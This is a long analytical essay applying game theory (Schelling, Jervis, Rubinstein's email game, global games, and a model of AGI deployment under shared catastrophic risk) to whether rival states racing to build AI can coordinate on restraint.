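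Adding one more level of knowledge does not prevent the race. Suppose A knows that B is alarmed and that B knows A is alarmed, but A thinks B mistakes it for a doubter, a side that sees only a 0.3 chance that B is alarmed. A then thinks B will expect it to race and will race in response, so A races. B races for the same reason if it has the same beliefs about A.

| What holds for both sides | Highest chance each gives the other's restraint | Result |
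|---|---|---|
| Unalarmed | does not matter | both race |
| Alarmed, but gives the other's alarm 0.3 | 0.3 | both race |
| Knows the other is alarmed, but thinks the other gives its own alarm 0.3 | 0 | both race |
| Knows that the other knows, but thinks the other takes it for a doubter | 0 | both race |
| Alarm is common knowledge | 1 | both restrain or both race |

A doubter races, and so does a side that is sure it faces a doubter, a side that is sure its rival is sure of facing a doubter, and so on. The two sides can be right about each other through any number of steps and still race because of a doubt at the next one. At each step, a side will race even if it isn't sure, as long as it gives a probability above 0.6 to the kind of rival that would race, because that leaves less than 0.4 for restraint.

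In these examples the sides are mistaken about each other, but sides that make no mistakes can also end up racing. Suppose each side has a 30 percent chance of being alarmed, independently of the other. If a side is alarmed, its rival's spies have a 30 percent chance of finding out, and the side cannot tell whether they have. Now suppose both sides are alarmed and both sets of spies succeed. A knows that B is alarmed, but correctly puts the chance that B's spies failed at 70 percent. If they had failed, B would put the chance that A is alarmed at about 23 percent and would race. A is therefore at most 30 percent confident that B will show restraint, so A races, and B does the same for the same reason. All these beliefs could come from one of Harsanyi's lotteries. If the spies had a 60 percent chance of success, two sides that each knew the other was alarmed could both show restraint in equilibrium.

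The remedy depends on which knowledge is missing. A convincing safety study can raise A's estimate of the danger, but if only A reads it, A learns nothing about B. Good intelligence can show A that B is alarmed, but if A gathers it in secret, B does not learn that A knows.

All this assumes that neither side changes its estimate of the danger when it learns the other's. That is reasonable if both have seen the same evidence and disagree about it. If they have seen different evidence, each could treat the other's alarm as further evidence of danger and change its own estimate.

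### Schelling's burglar

Worries of this kind predate the AI race. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked whether the fear of being attacked could reinforce itself. The paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling described this spiral as "He thinks we think he thinks we think", and asked whether two rational players could fall victim to it.

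In Schelling's main example, peace is worth 1 to each player and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack gives 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. This is a coordination game, and he assumed that the players would choose peace whenever both could see that it was best for both. He then gave each player a fixed probability of attacking even when it should not, because of irrationality, a hidden taste for war or an accident. Both players know both probabilities.

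If each side has a 0.2 probability of attacking even after choosing peace, then choosing peace is worth 0.64 to a player and attacking a player that has chosen peace is worth 0.4. Both therefore choose peace, and the risk of attack stays at 0.2 a side. If the probability is 0.8 on each side, choosing peace is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack for certain. If even one player's probability is above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

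Schelling set out to explain how fears build up gradually, but found that they either make no difference or lead straight to war. The alarmed sides behave similarly, since they are certain to race when the known chance of alarm is 0.3 but can hold back when it is 0.6.

Fears build up by degrees if each player responds to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to attack, as a nervous householder might, or a committee whose vote depends on who turns up. Schelling's most telling example is a warning system that sometimes mistakes a seagull for a bomber. A commander who thinks an attack is more likely will act on weaker evidence, which makes him more likely to attack because of a seagull. His opponent sees this and starts to act on weaker evidence too. Depending on the numbers, this process either settles down or keeps escalating. A government watching for signs that its rival has secretly resumed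 full-speed AI development must likewise decide how much evidence to demand.

Schelling deliberately made the basic probabilities in his first model common knowledge. Otherwise, he wrote, he would have had to specify what each player guesses about them, what each guesses that the other guesses, and so on. He had no formula to generate such a series. The examples with alarmed sides show that two sides can race because of what each thinks the other believes, even when there is no danger of facing a committed racer and both know it.

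### Jervis and the security dilemma

Schelling's players face an attack that could come at any moment. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the stag hunt to slower rivalries, such as building fleets. In his account, a hunter who prefers deer may still fear that another will run off after a rabbit, because the other might not understand the situation, might be unable to control himself, or might fear that a third hunter is unreliable. Voicing any of these fears makes things worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect the speaker to desert.

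States face further difficulties that the hunters do not. A government that wants only to keep what it has cannot bind its successors, so even a state that knew exactly what its rival's leaders think today could not be sure what the rival will do later. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also make other states less safe, which is what Jervis meant by the security dilemma. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel the British fleet could seize their colonies and stop their trade, whatever Britain intended.

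In an AI race, a state that races because it fears its rival looks much like one that races because it does not believe in the danger. Jervis described how a state can make this worse by assuming that others know its aims are defensive, and then treating their reaction as proof of hostility. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggression. He suggested that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

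An alarmed side could make Acheson's mistake too. Suppose A races only out of fear of B and assumes B knows this. When B speeds up in response, A concludes that B must be indifferent to the danger, because an alarmed B would have had no reason to race. But B may be alarmed too, and may have drawn the same conclusion about A. So a side can err by either overestimating or underestimating how well its rival understands its fears.

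Jervis drew practical advice from the same reasoning. If the rival will cooperate when it expects cooperation, a state should show that it plans to cooperate and that it expects the rival to do the same. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured John F. Kennedy that his government understood it could not win by attacking the United States. The United States therefore had no need to strike first. A state can also make the rival less afraid of being exploited. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. In the running example, a larger prize for second place would have a similar effect because it would lower g.

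### How can a few committed armers start an arms race?

In the example with two kinds of side, alarm that is 99 percent likely poses no problem. But Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that even a tiny chance of facing a committed armer can make an arms race certain. Their two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build new weapons:

- If neither builds, both get 0.
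- A player that builds alone makes a small gain but pays its own cost of building.
- A player that does not build while its rival does suffers a loss larger than any possible cost of building.
- If both build, each pays its own cost.

The cost of building can be political or moral as well as financial, and each player knows only its own. (Baliga and Sjöström call this cost c, but it is unrelated to the catastrophe cost.) The two players' costs are drawn independently from the same continuous range, and everything else is common knowledge. A player is a committed armer if its cost is smaller than the gain from being the only one to build, which makes building its dominant strategy. Every other player would rather nobody built, but will build if it expects its rival to.

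Some made-up numbers show how the fear spreads. Suppose a player gains 0.1 from building alone and loses 15 if caught without new weapons, and each player's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The 1 percent of players with costs below 0.1 are committed armers. Given that 1 percent risk of losing 15, building is also worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below about 0.25, so at least 2.5 percent of players build. That larger risk raises the threshold to about 0.47 and the share who build to 4.7 percent. The share then rises to 8, 13, 20, 31, 48 and 72 percent, and at the next step everybody builds. An arms race is therefore certain, even though there is a 98 percent chance that neither player is a committed armer.

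Arming spreads this way only if each side is very uncertain about its rival. The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that for every possible cost k, the probability that a player's cost of arming is no higher than k is at least k divided by the loss from being caught without weapons. The condition always holds when all costs in the range are equally likely. If instead the other 99 percent of players had costs between 5 and 10, none of them would have costs low enough to follow the committed armers, and arming would not spread.

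Common knowledge about one player is also enough to prevent the spread. Suppose everyone knows that player 2 has a cost of 5. A 1 percent risk is not enough to make player 2 build, and player 1 knows this, so player 1 has no reason to build unless it is a committed armer itself. Both can then refrain in equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström therefore attribute the arms race to *mutual* distrust.

The same reasoning applies to the running example if estimates of the catastrophe cost, c, vary continuously. Suppose each side's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60, independently of the other's. A side that estimates c below 16 races whatever its rival does, and 27 percent of possible rivals are in this group. So no side can be more than 73 percent confident that its rival will show restraint, which is too little for a side whose estimate is below 21.8. Those sides race too, which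 raises the share of racers to 36 percent and the cut-off to about 25. After ten such steps the cut-off passes 60 and every side races, including one at the top of the range, which would have needed only 27 percent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back.

But if the range runs from 0 to 80, the process stops when the cut-off reaches about 22, and sides more alarmed than that can hold back. For the fear to reach everyone, at least half of the possible rivals must put c below 32, at least 60 percent below 40, and at least 90 percent below 160, with similar minimums in between. The fear can reach everyone when committed racers are rare, but only if many other sides are barely alarmed enough to prefer mutual restraint.

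Baliga and Sjöström's assumption of independent draws is reasonable for a leader's love of prestige or the political damage from a weapons programme. It fits the danger of AI less well, because governments can read the same research. Their estimates of the danger would then tend to move together, and even small private differences between those estimates could affect whether they race.

### What can talk achieve?

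In Baliga and Sjöström's second model, the players can first send each other non-binding messages that don't directly affect their payoffs. Every player wants its rival to stay unarmed, so one would expect them all to claim to be peaceful, which would make the claim uninformative. Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which the messages carry information, though the most dangerous players don't sound aggressive. Players with the lowest costs of building, including all the committed armers, say "Dove" and then build. Players with high costs, almost everyone, also say "Dove", but don't build if their rival says it too. A group in between says "Hawk". If both players say "Hawk", neither builds, but if one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build.

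Players between the peaceful ones and the committed armers care most about matching their rival, and by saying "Hawk" they find out exactly what it will do. This stops fear from spreading to everyone else, since it could spread only through them. A peaceful player that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either as peaceful as itself or one of the rare deceivers, and it can accept that risk. If committed armers are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

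As a historical example of such deception, Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 agreement to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British one, which he did not intend to respect. Ignoring the messages is also always an equilibrium for both players. And talk cannot help when committed racers are common. In the running example with a 0.3 chance of alarm, seven out of ten possible rivals would race regardless, and all of them would gain by claiming to be alarmed, so an alarmed side would learn nothing from such a claim. A message that was hard to fake, or that the rival could verify, might work better.

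### What if the catastrophe is much worse?

The argument so far depends on g being a sizeable fraction of c. If c were 1,600 instead of 40, an alarmed side would need to be only 1 percent confident of its rival's restraint to show restraint itself. A 0.3 chance that the rival is alarmed would be more than enough, provided that alarmed rivals show restraint. Doubts about what the rival believes would matter only if, at every step, a side was more than 99 percent sure they were justified.

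This objection is serious because people who fear AI often have human extinction in mind. Katzke and Futerman base their case for imperfect verification on it. They quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. For someone with his priorities, g/c is close to zero.

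The reply, as in Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty, is that the first-mover gain rises with the danger. If the difference between winning and losing is 800 instead of 80, g is 160. With c at 400, an alarmed side again needs 40 percent confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last as reasonable. In a model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the worst outcome for the state that falls behind is that the leader uses a decisive advantage to violate that state's sovereignty. Only the leader knows whether it would do this, so g also depends on beliefs about the rival. A side that expects a harsh winner has more to gain by racing.

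What matters is how much worse a catastrophe would be than coming second, and how much racing adds to the risk of one. If racing against a restrained rival improves a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, as in the running example, these two numbers determine how confident a side must be that its rival will restrain:

| Harm from catastrophe, compared with coming second instead of first | Racing adds 5 points of risk | Racing adds 10 points | Racing adds 25 points |
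|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | race regardless | race regardless | 80% |
| 10 times as bad | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 100 times as bad | 4% | 2% | 0.8% |

The reply works well for a government that thinks defeat would be about as bad as extinction. If a government thinks extinction would be 100 times worse, even a little trust in the other side is enough to justify not racing, unless racing adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction.

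But greater danger does not always make restraint easier. Suppose a second racer adds to the danger, unlike in the RAND model, so that the expected loss is 10 with one racer and 40 with two. A side then gets 66 by racing alone, 60 from mutual restraint, 34 by restraining alone and 20 from mutual racing. It does best by racing if its rival restrains and by restraining if its rival races. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and Jervis warned that a stag hunt can turn into it when mutual defection becomes costly enough. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) likewise found, in a bargaining model of conflict between states, that a higher cost of conflict can make conflict either more or less likely. In Chicken, each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down, and a side that shows its fear gives its rival a reason to race.

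## Is it enough for the danger to be almost common knowledge?

Two sides that both fear a catastrophe can still race because of a doubt somewhere in the chain of what each believes about the other. No government can rule out every such doubt. Messages get lost, officials misunderstand briefings, and two teams of experts rarely estimate a danger at exactly the same level. If restraint required strict common knowledge, it would be impossible, so it matters how close to common knowledge the two sides need to get. That depends largely on whether a side must be more or less than half sure that its rival will hold back before it will hold back too.

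### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists met this problem in networks that can lose messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

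Suppose the first general sends word to attack at dawn and the messenger gets through. The first general doesn't know this, so he won't attack yet. The second general sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives. But the second general doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that the first won't attack without it. The first could confirm the confirmation, but then he wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

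Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some number were, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him. One fewer message would therefore be enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest. Each message that arrives adds at most one step to the chain of what each general knows about the other's knowledge, and common knowledge requires an infinite chain.

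The generals fail because they insist on certainty. A real general might attack if he were 99 percent sure of support, and a few confirmations would seem to justify that confidence.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, put the same problem to players who accept a risk when the odds are good enough. His players face one of two situations and want to match both the situation and each other. With his two actions renamed "race" and "restrain", and with 2 and 4 as example values for the gain and the loss, the payoffs are these:

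| Payoff to one side | Racing is safe | Racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| It races, rival restrains | 0 | 0 |
| It restrains, rival races | −4 | −4 |

The argument works for any numbers as long as the loss from restraining alone is larger than the gain from getting it right together.

Only side A learns whether racing is dangerous. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a message to B. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 percent, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each side can see how many messages its own computer has sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the first situation an initial probability of 51 percent and the second 49 percent.

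If racing is safe, A knows it and races. The rest follows step by step:

1. Suppose B has received nothing. Either racing is safe (51 percent), or it is dangerous and A's message got lost (1 percent of 49 percent). B is therefore 99 percent sure that racing is safe and that A will race, so B races.
2. Suppose A has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either that message got lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and will race. Restraint would give A about −1 on average, even if B restrains whenever it has heard the warning. Racing gives at least 0, so A races although it knows that racing is dangerous.
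3. Suppose B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. Either the confirmation got lost, in which case A is in the position just described and will race, or A's next message got lost. The odds are the same as before, so B races.

The same reasoning applies to a side that has sent two messages, or two hundred. If the danger were common knowledge, both sides could show restraint and get 2. Instead they race and get 0, even though the chain of each knowing that the other knows of the danger may be hundreds of steps long. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper, found that this result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

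The induction works because a side that has heard nothing back puts the chance that its last message arrived at just under a half, which is too low to justify restraint. In Rubinstein's game, a side that holds back gains 2 if its rival does the same and loses 4 if it doesn't, so it must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back.

In the running example, each side restrains only if it is at least g/c sure that its rival will too, which is 40 percent when the catastrophe cost c is 40. Suppose A learns that c is 40 rather than 10 and its computer warns B in the same way. After one unconfirmed message, A is 49.75 percent sure that B has received the warning. That is enough for A to restrain if it expects a warned rival to restrain, and B can restrain as soon as the warning arrives, so the confirmations make no difference. If c is 20, A must be 80 percent sure, so 49.75 percent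 is not enough, and the reasoning runs through every step as in Rubinstein's game.

### When each side sees the danger slightly differently

Players can also fall just short of common knowledge when no messages are lost. Two governments may both study the danger carefully and reach almost the same estimate, while neither knows the other's exactly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) analysed games of this kind, which they called global games. Chance selects the payoffs from a wide range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small error of its own.

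In the running example, suppose each side's estimate of c is within 1 of the true value, with all errors in that range equally likely. Before the sides make their estimates, all values of c are equally likely. As in earlier examples, each side acts on its own estimate.

A side with an estimate below 16 races whatever its rival does, because c is then smaller than the first-mover gain g. A side with an estimate of 16.5 would need to be 97 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back, but it sees a 28 percent chance that the rival's estimate is below 16, so it races too. By the same calculation, every side with an estimate below about 17.2 races.

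Once that is clear, a side just above 17.2 has to worry about rivals just below it. The cut-off moves to 18.2, then to 19.1 and 19.9, and keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 32. A side exactly at the cut-off always thinks its rival is equally likely to be above or below it, so it sees a one-half chance that the rival will show restraint. That chance is just enough to make restraint worthwhile at 32, which is twice g.

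So if c is 30 and this is common knowledge, both sides can restrain and get 60 each. But if each side estimates c with a small private error, both race and get 30, even though they know a great deal about each other. If both estimates are exactly 30, A knows that B's is at least 28, and knows that B knows that A's is at least 26. After six such steps, both estimates must still be at least 18, which is too high for either side to race regardless of what the other does. If better science made the errors a tenth as large, the chain would hold for almost seventy steps, but the cut-off would still rise to 32 and both sides would still race.

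In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, also from 1993, van Damme and Carlsson call this a "remote influence". The possibility that c is below 16 affects what a side does when c is 30, even though nobody then thinks c is anywhere near that low. They explain it with Rousseau's hunters, each of whom estimates how many hares the forest holds. A hunter who thinks there are slightly too few hares to justify leaving his post will suspect that a companion has counted slightly more. A hunter who counts even fewer will worry that a companion has that suspicion, and so on down to a forest with hardly any hares.

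The equilibrium that survives is the risk-dominant one, which Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten had already proposed on other grounds. In a game with two identical players and two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its choice is better for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to make either choice. In the running example, racing is risk-dominant when c is between 16 and 32, and restraint is risk-dominant above 32.

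Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, and many game theorists would expect sensible players to reach it. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming the players reason as a group. They give the example of a bet in which a person wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both do best if both accept, but van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

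The type of uncertainty matters too. If two hunters each have an independent 1 percent chance of meeting a hare, they can rely on each other almost completely, and the hunt can go ahead. Private errors about a shared figure are more damaging because they leave every hunter equally unsure whether his companion has seen a slightly higher or lower figure than he has. The danger of AI is closer to a shared figure, at least where governments draw on the same research.

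Restraint is also harder with more sides. If one racer is enough to expose everyone to the danger, van Damme and Carlsson's formula implies that a side at the cut-off believes there is only a 1/n chance that all the others will show restraint, where n is the number of sides. If g stays at 16, the cut-off rises from 32 with two sides to 48 with three and 80 with five.

### What happens above the cut-off?

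Above 32, racing no longer spreads, and the two sides can either both hold back or both race. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, no level of danger would make one side stop alone, so restraint has no starting point from which to spread, as racing does from below 16. If each side expects the other to race at every estimate, both will race.

The outcome is different if some level of danger would make a side stop alone, as in the "safe harmony" case that Roussel and colleagues describe. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, pausing was dominant above a cost of 8.9 and racing below 1.6. Their model does not determine what the states will do between those costs.

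Small private errors in each state's estimate of the cost would leave only one possible outcome. Racing spreads upward from 1.6 and pausing spreads downward from 8.9 until they meet at about 2.9. By the same formulas, this is the cost at which a state that thinks its rival equally likely to race or pause is indifferent. Both states race below 2.9 and pause above it. Imperfect knowledge would therefore help restraint over most of the range between 1.6 and 8.9, where restraint had been only one of two possible outcomes.

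This depends on whether stopping alone makes a catastrophe less likely, which nobody has tested. If a government thinks its own restraint would not change the danger, the RAND model applies instead, and both outcomes remain possible above 32.

### How much shared belief is enough?

Rubinstein's players and the sides in the global game have long chains of knowledge and still race. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed that a different approximation of common knowledge is much more useful. It keeps every step of the endless chain but relaxes the certainty required at each one. A fact is common p-belief if each player thinks it at least p likely, thinks it at least p likely that all of them think so, and so on. With p at 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

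As with common knowledge, we can skip checking every step if we find an event that, whenever it happens, makes everyone at least p sure both that it has happened and that the fact in question is true. Suppose a trusted inspector briefs both governments together on the danger, and each comes away 90 percent sure that the other took in the briefing and believed it. The event that both governments took in and believed the briefing then meets this condition with p = 0.9, so the danger is common 0.9-belief.

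Suppose a choice is best for each player whenever that player is at least p sure that the others will make it too. Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that there is then an equilibrium in which everyone makes that choice whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. In the running example with c at 40, p is 0.4. Suppose each side plans to restrain whenever the chance seems at least 0.4 that it is common 0.4-belief that both are alarmed. When both sides judge the chance to be that high, each is at least 40 percent sure that the other will restrain, so neither has a reason to abandon the plan.

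This does not contradict Rubinstein, because his messages create a great deal of knowledge but little common belief. At every point in the exchange, the side waiting for a reply thinks the probability that its last message arrived is slightly below one half. The danger therefore never becomes common p-belief for any p above one half, however many messages the sides exchange. Morris and Shin show that private errors have the same effect. In their two-player global game with normally distributed errors, it is never common p-belief, for any p above one half, that the payoff is above a given level. This is because a player whose estimate is exactly at any cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it.

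How information reaches the two sides can therefore matter more than how often they confirm it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces Rubinstein's chain with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each side one warning, and each warning has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. A side that receives its warning is 99 percent sure that its rival has received one too. If both warnings arrive, each side knows of the danger but does not know that the other knows. The danger is still common 0.99-belief, which is enough for restraint even with the payoffs in Rubinstein's game.

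The table compares the two routes in the running example. The third column covers both the automatic messages and the small private errors.

| Catastrophe cost c | Trust that restraint requires | After messages or private estimates | After a joint briefing that each is 90% sure the other took in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | impossible to meet | both race | both race |
| 20 | 80% | both race | restraint possible |
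| 30 | 53% | both race | restraint possible |
| 40 | 40% | restraint possible | restraint possible |

When restraint requires only common p-belief with p below one half, the sides may not need a special event to create it. Morris and Shin report a theorem by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris which implies that, with two players and p below one half, a fact that was very likely from the outset is also very likely to be common p-belief, however the players' private information is arranged. With c at 40, two sides that were almost certain to be alarmed could therefore almost always restrain themselves.

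The theorem assumes that both sides' beliefs come from a single lottery of the kind Harsanyi described. That assumption fails if both sides are alarmed but each is wrongly convinced that the other takes it for a doubter. They can then race even when the cost is 40 or much higher. Requiring little trust protects restraint against noise, but not against firmly held mistakes like these.

### Do real players reason like this?

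A strong objection to the electronic mail game is that its argument needs a further step for every message, and nobody thinks through hundreds of steps. A government that had exchanged fifty confirmations with its rival would probably consider the matter settled. If both governments did, both would hold back and neither would regret it.

The objection also seems to apply to global games. With errors of up to 1, raising the cut-off from 16 to 30 takes about fifty rounds of reasoning. But Morris and Shin reply that players who are unsure what the others will do can reach the same choice much more simply, by treating every possibility as equally likely. In the running example, a government with no idea what its rival will do gives restraint an even chance and races if c is below 32, without thinking about anybody's beliefs about beliefs. Van Damme and Carlsson concede that Rousseau's hunters,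 who gave no thought even to the next day, were far less rational than the players in their proof.

The reply shows only that simple players could behave as the theory predicts. Laboratory tests are a better guide to whether they do. The reply also applies only to players who have no idea what to expect. Two governments with a record of keeping agreements would have some reason to assume more than an even chance, and at c = 30 they would need only slightly more.

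A second objection concerns what the sides can both see. In the global game above, all information about the danger is private. Morris and Shin add a public signal, such as a published report, in a game where investing pays θ if everyone else invests and θ − 1 if nobody does, while staying out pays 0. The players do not know θ. Let τ be the typical error of the public signal and σ the typical error of each private one. The game has a single equilibrium for every possible public signal only if

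(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If τ is 0.1, the private errors must be no more than about a third as large as the public one. If τ is 0.01, they must be no more than about 1/28 as large. So as public information improves, private information must improve much faster to keep the outcome unique. Otherwise both equilibria can return, because the players can base their expectations of each other on information they have all seen.

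Much of the evidence about AI risk is public, so this objection weakens the gloomiest reading of the global game. With a clear enough public report, restraint becomes possible again when c is between 16 and 32. But two governments can read the same report and draw different private conclusions about how seriously to take it, and nobody knows how large those differences are. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list a related criticism of their approach, that it is unclear what the noisy signals represent in real life. The approach also assumes that how the signals arise is common knowledge, an assumption they had earlier called hard to defend literally.

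These results suggest that a government in a race should worry more about whether both sides have witnessed something that each expects the other to take seriously than about how many times they have confirmed their fears to each other. As the stakes rise, the confidence each side needs in that expectation falls from 90 percent when c is barely above g to a few percent when c is many times larger than g. Such an event makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. At c = 30, even after a briefing that neither side doubts the other understood, a side that still expects its rival to race does better by racing.

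## Can a danger that everyone shares fail to deter anyone?

In the running example, the worse the catastrophe would be, the less confident a side needs to be in its rival's restraint before it holds back too. But David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that the size of the danger makes no difference once a race is under way. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two states that would both suffer if either deployed an unsafe AGI. In the model, each state deploys as soon as being first is better than being second, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan published a revised version in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

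The states Tan describes agree on the danger, and each knows that the other sees it too. If he is right, making the danger common knowledge would not stop a race that had already begun.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan starts from the theory of real options, which is about when to make an investment that cannot be undone. If the outcome is very uncertain, an investor usually gains by waiting to learn more. Tan asks how the value of waiting changes when a rival may go first and a failure would ruin both.

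In his model, the first deployment ends the race. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of an AGI that its builder controls.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- D is the loss to each side if it is unsafe.
- I is what the first side pays to deploy.
- S is the share of V that the second side gets. Tan expects it to be close to 0, because the winner would dominate every field.

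The expected payoffs are then:

- First to deploy: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1−π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1−π)D, is the same whether a side is first or second, so it cancels when Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point of indifference. This gives the pre-emption threshold, V = I/((1−2S)π), above which each side would rather be first than second.

Deploying is worth more than nothing only above a different threshold, V = (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π). Here D does not cancel.

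Suppose the AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, S is 0, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The pre-emption threshold is then 10/0.8, or 12.5, and the break-even threshold is 210/0.8, or 262.5. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region because a side that deploys there expects to lose. At V = 100, the first side to deploy expects −130 and the second expects −200, so each would rather be first even though both expect to lose.

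If A planned to deploy when V reached 100, B would do better to deploy at 99, so A would do better to deploy at 98, and so on. The undercutting stops only at 12.5, where both sides expect −200 and going first is no longer an advantage.

If D doubles to 2,000, the pre-emption threshold stays at 12.5 while the break-even threshold rises to 512.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which the sides deploy at an expected loss. Haste hurts both sides, because in Tan's model doubling the research time would raise the chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.96. At V = 100, the two sides together would then expect to gain 6 from deployment instead of losing 330.

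### The contrast with nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the prospect of mutual destruction is supposed to have kept both sides from attacking. Tan explains the difference with a similar formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, and let D be the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A side that waits survives and gets about 0, so striking first is worthwhile only if V is above (I + (1−π)D)/π. A larger D raises this threshold, so here it does deter. With the numbers above, the threshold is again 262.5, but it would be 9,100 if a first strike had only a 10 percent chance of success.

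Like Hunter Ash, Tan argues that a state that loses the race to AGI has no second strike. He adds that if the AGI is out of control, the state that waited suffers as much as the one that deployed. In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, he wrote that mutually assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition".

But his nuclear threshold is the same formula as his break-even threshold for AGI when S is 0. The results differ because "waiting" means that nobody attacks in the nuclear case, but that the rival deploys in the AGI case. A nuclear state certain of an attack within the hour might also want to strike first, as Schelling's players do. Without a second strike, the rival has one less reason to hold back, but it still has to fear its own AGI, which carries an expected loss of 200.

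States might also be able to retaliate before deployment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Such a threat would work even against a state that did not fear its own AGI. But a state that carried out the threat might fire missiles at a data centre and risk nuclear war.

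Tan also considers what he calls warning shots, disasters serious enough to alarm everyone but not to end the race. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a model that helps someone make a new pathogen. Such an event might raise both sides' estimates of D, but D does not affect the pre-emption threshold, so he expects warning shots to fail unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.

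### What if nobody deploys?

Tan compares being first with being second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth 0 to each side, his thresholds divide the race into different games. The table uses the same numbers as before and includes his threshold for a planner who counts both sides' losses, (I + 2(1−π)D)/π, which is 512.5.

| Value of AGI | Best choice if the rival is about to deploy | Best choice if the rival never will | Result |
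|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | wait | wait | nobody deploys |
| 12.5 to 262.5 | deploy | wait | coordination game |
| 262.5 to 512.5 | deploy | deploy | prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 512.5 | deploy | deploy | the two sides gain on average |

The suicide region is exactly the range in which the sides are in a coordination game. Here, the running example's g corresponds to πV − I and its c to (1−π)D. At V = 100, g is 70 and c is 200, so a side should wait if it is more than 35 percent confident that its rival will never deploy. If D doubles, it needs to be only 17.5 percent confident. Tan presents the growth of the suicide region as bad news, but it can also help, because a greater danger turns prisoner's dilemmas into coordination games. A warning shot could help in the same way.

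The catastrophe cost also drops out of the running example when the rival is certain to race, so the arithmetic is the same in both models. The models differ in whether the rival can still choose not to race.

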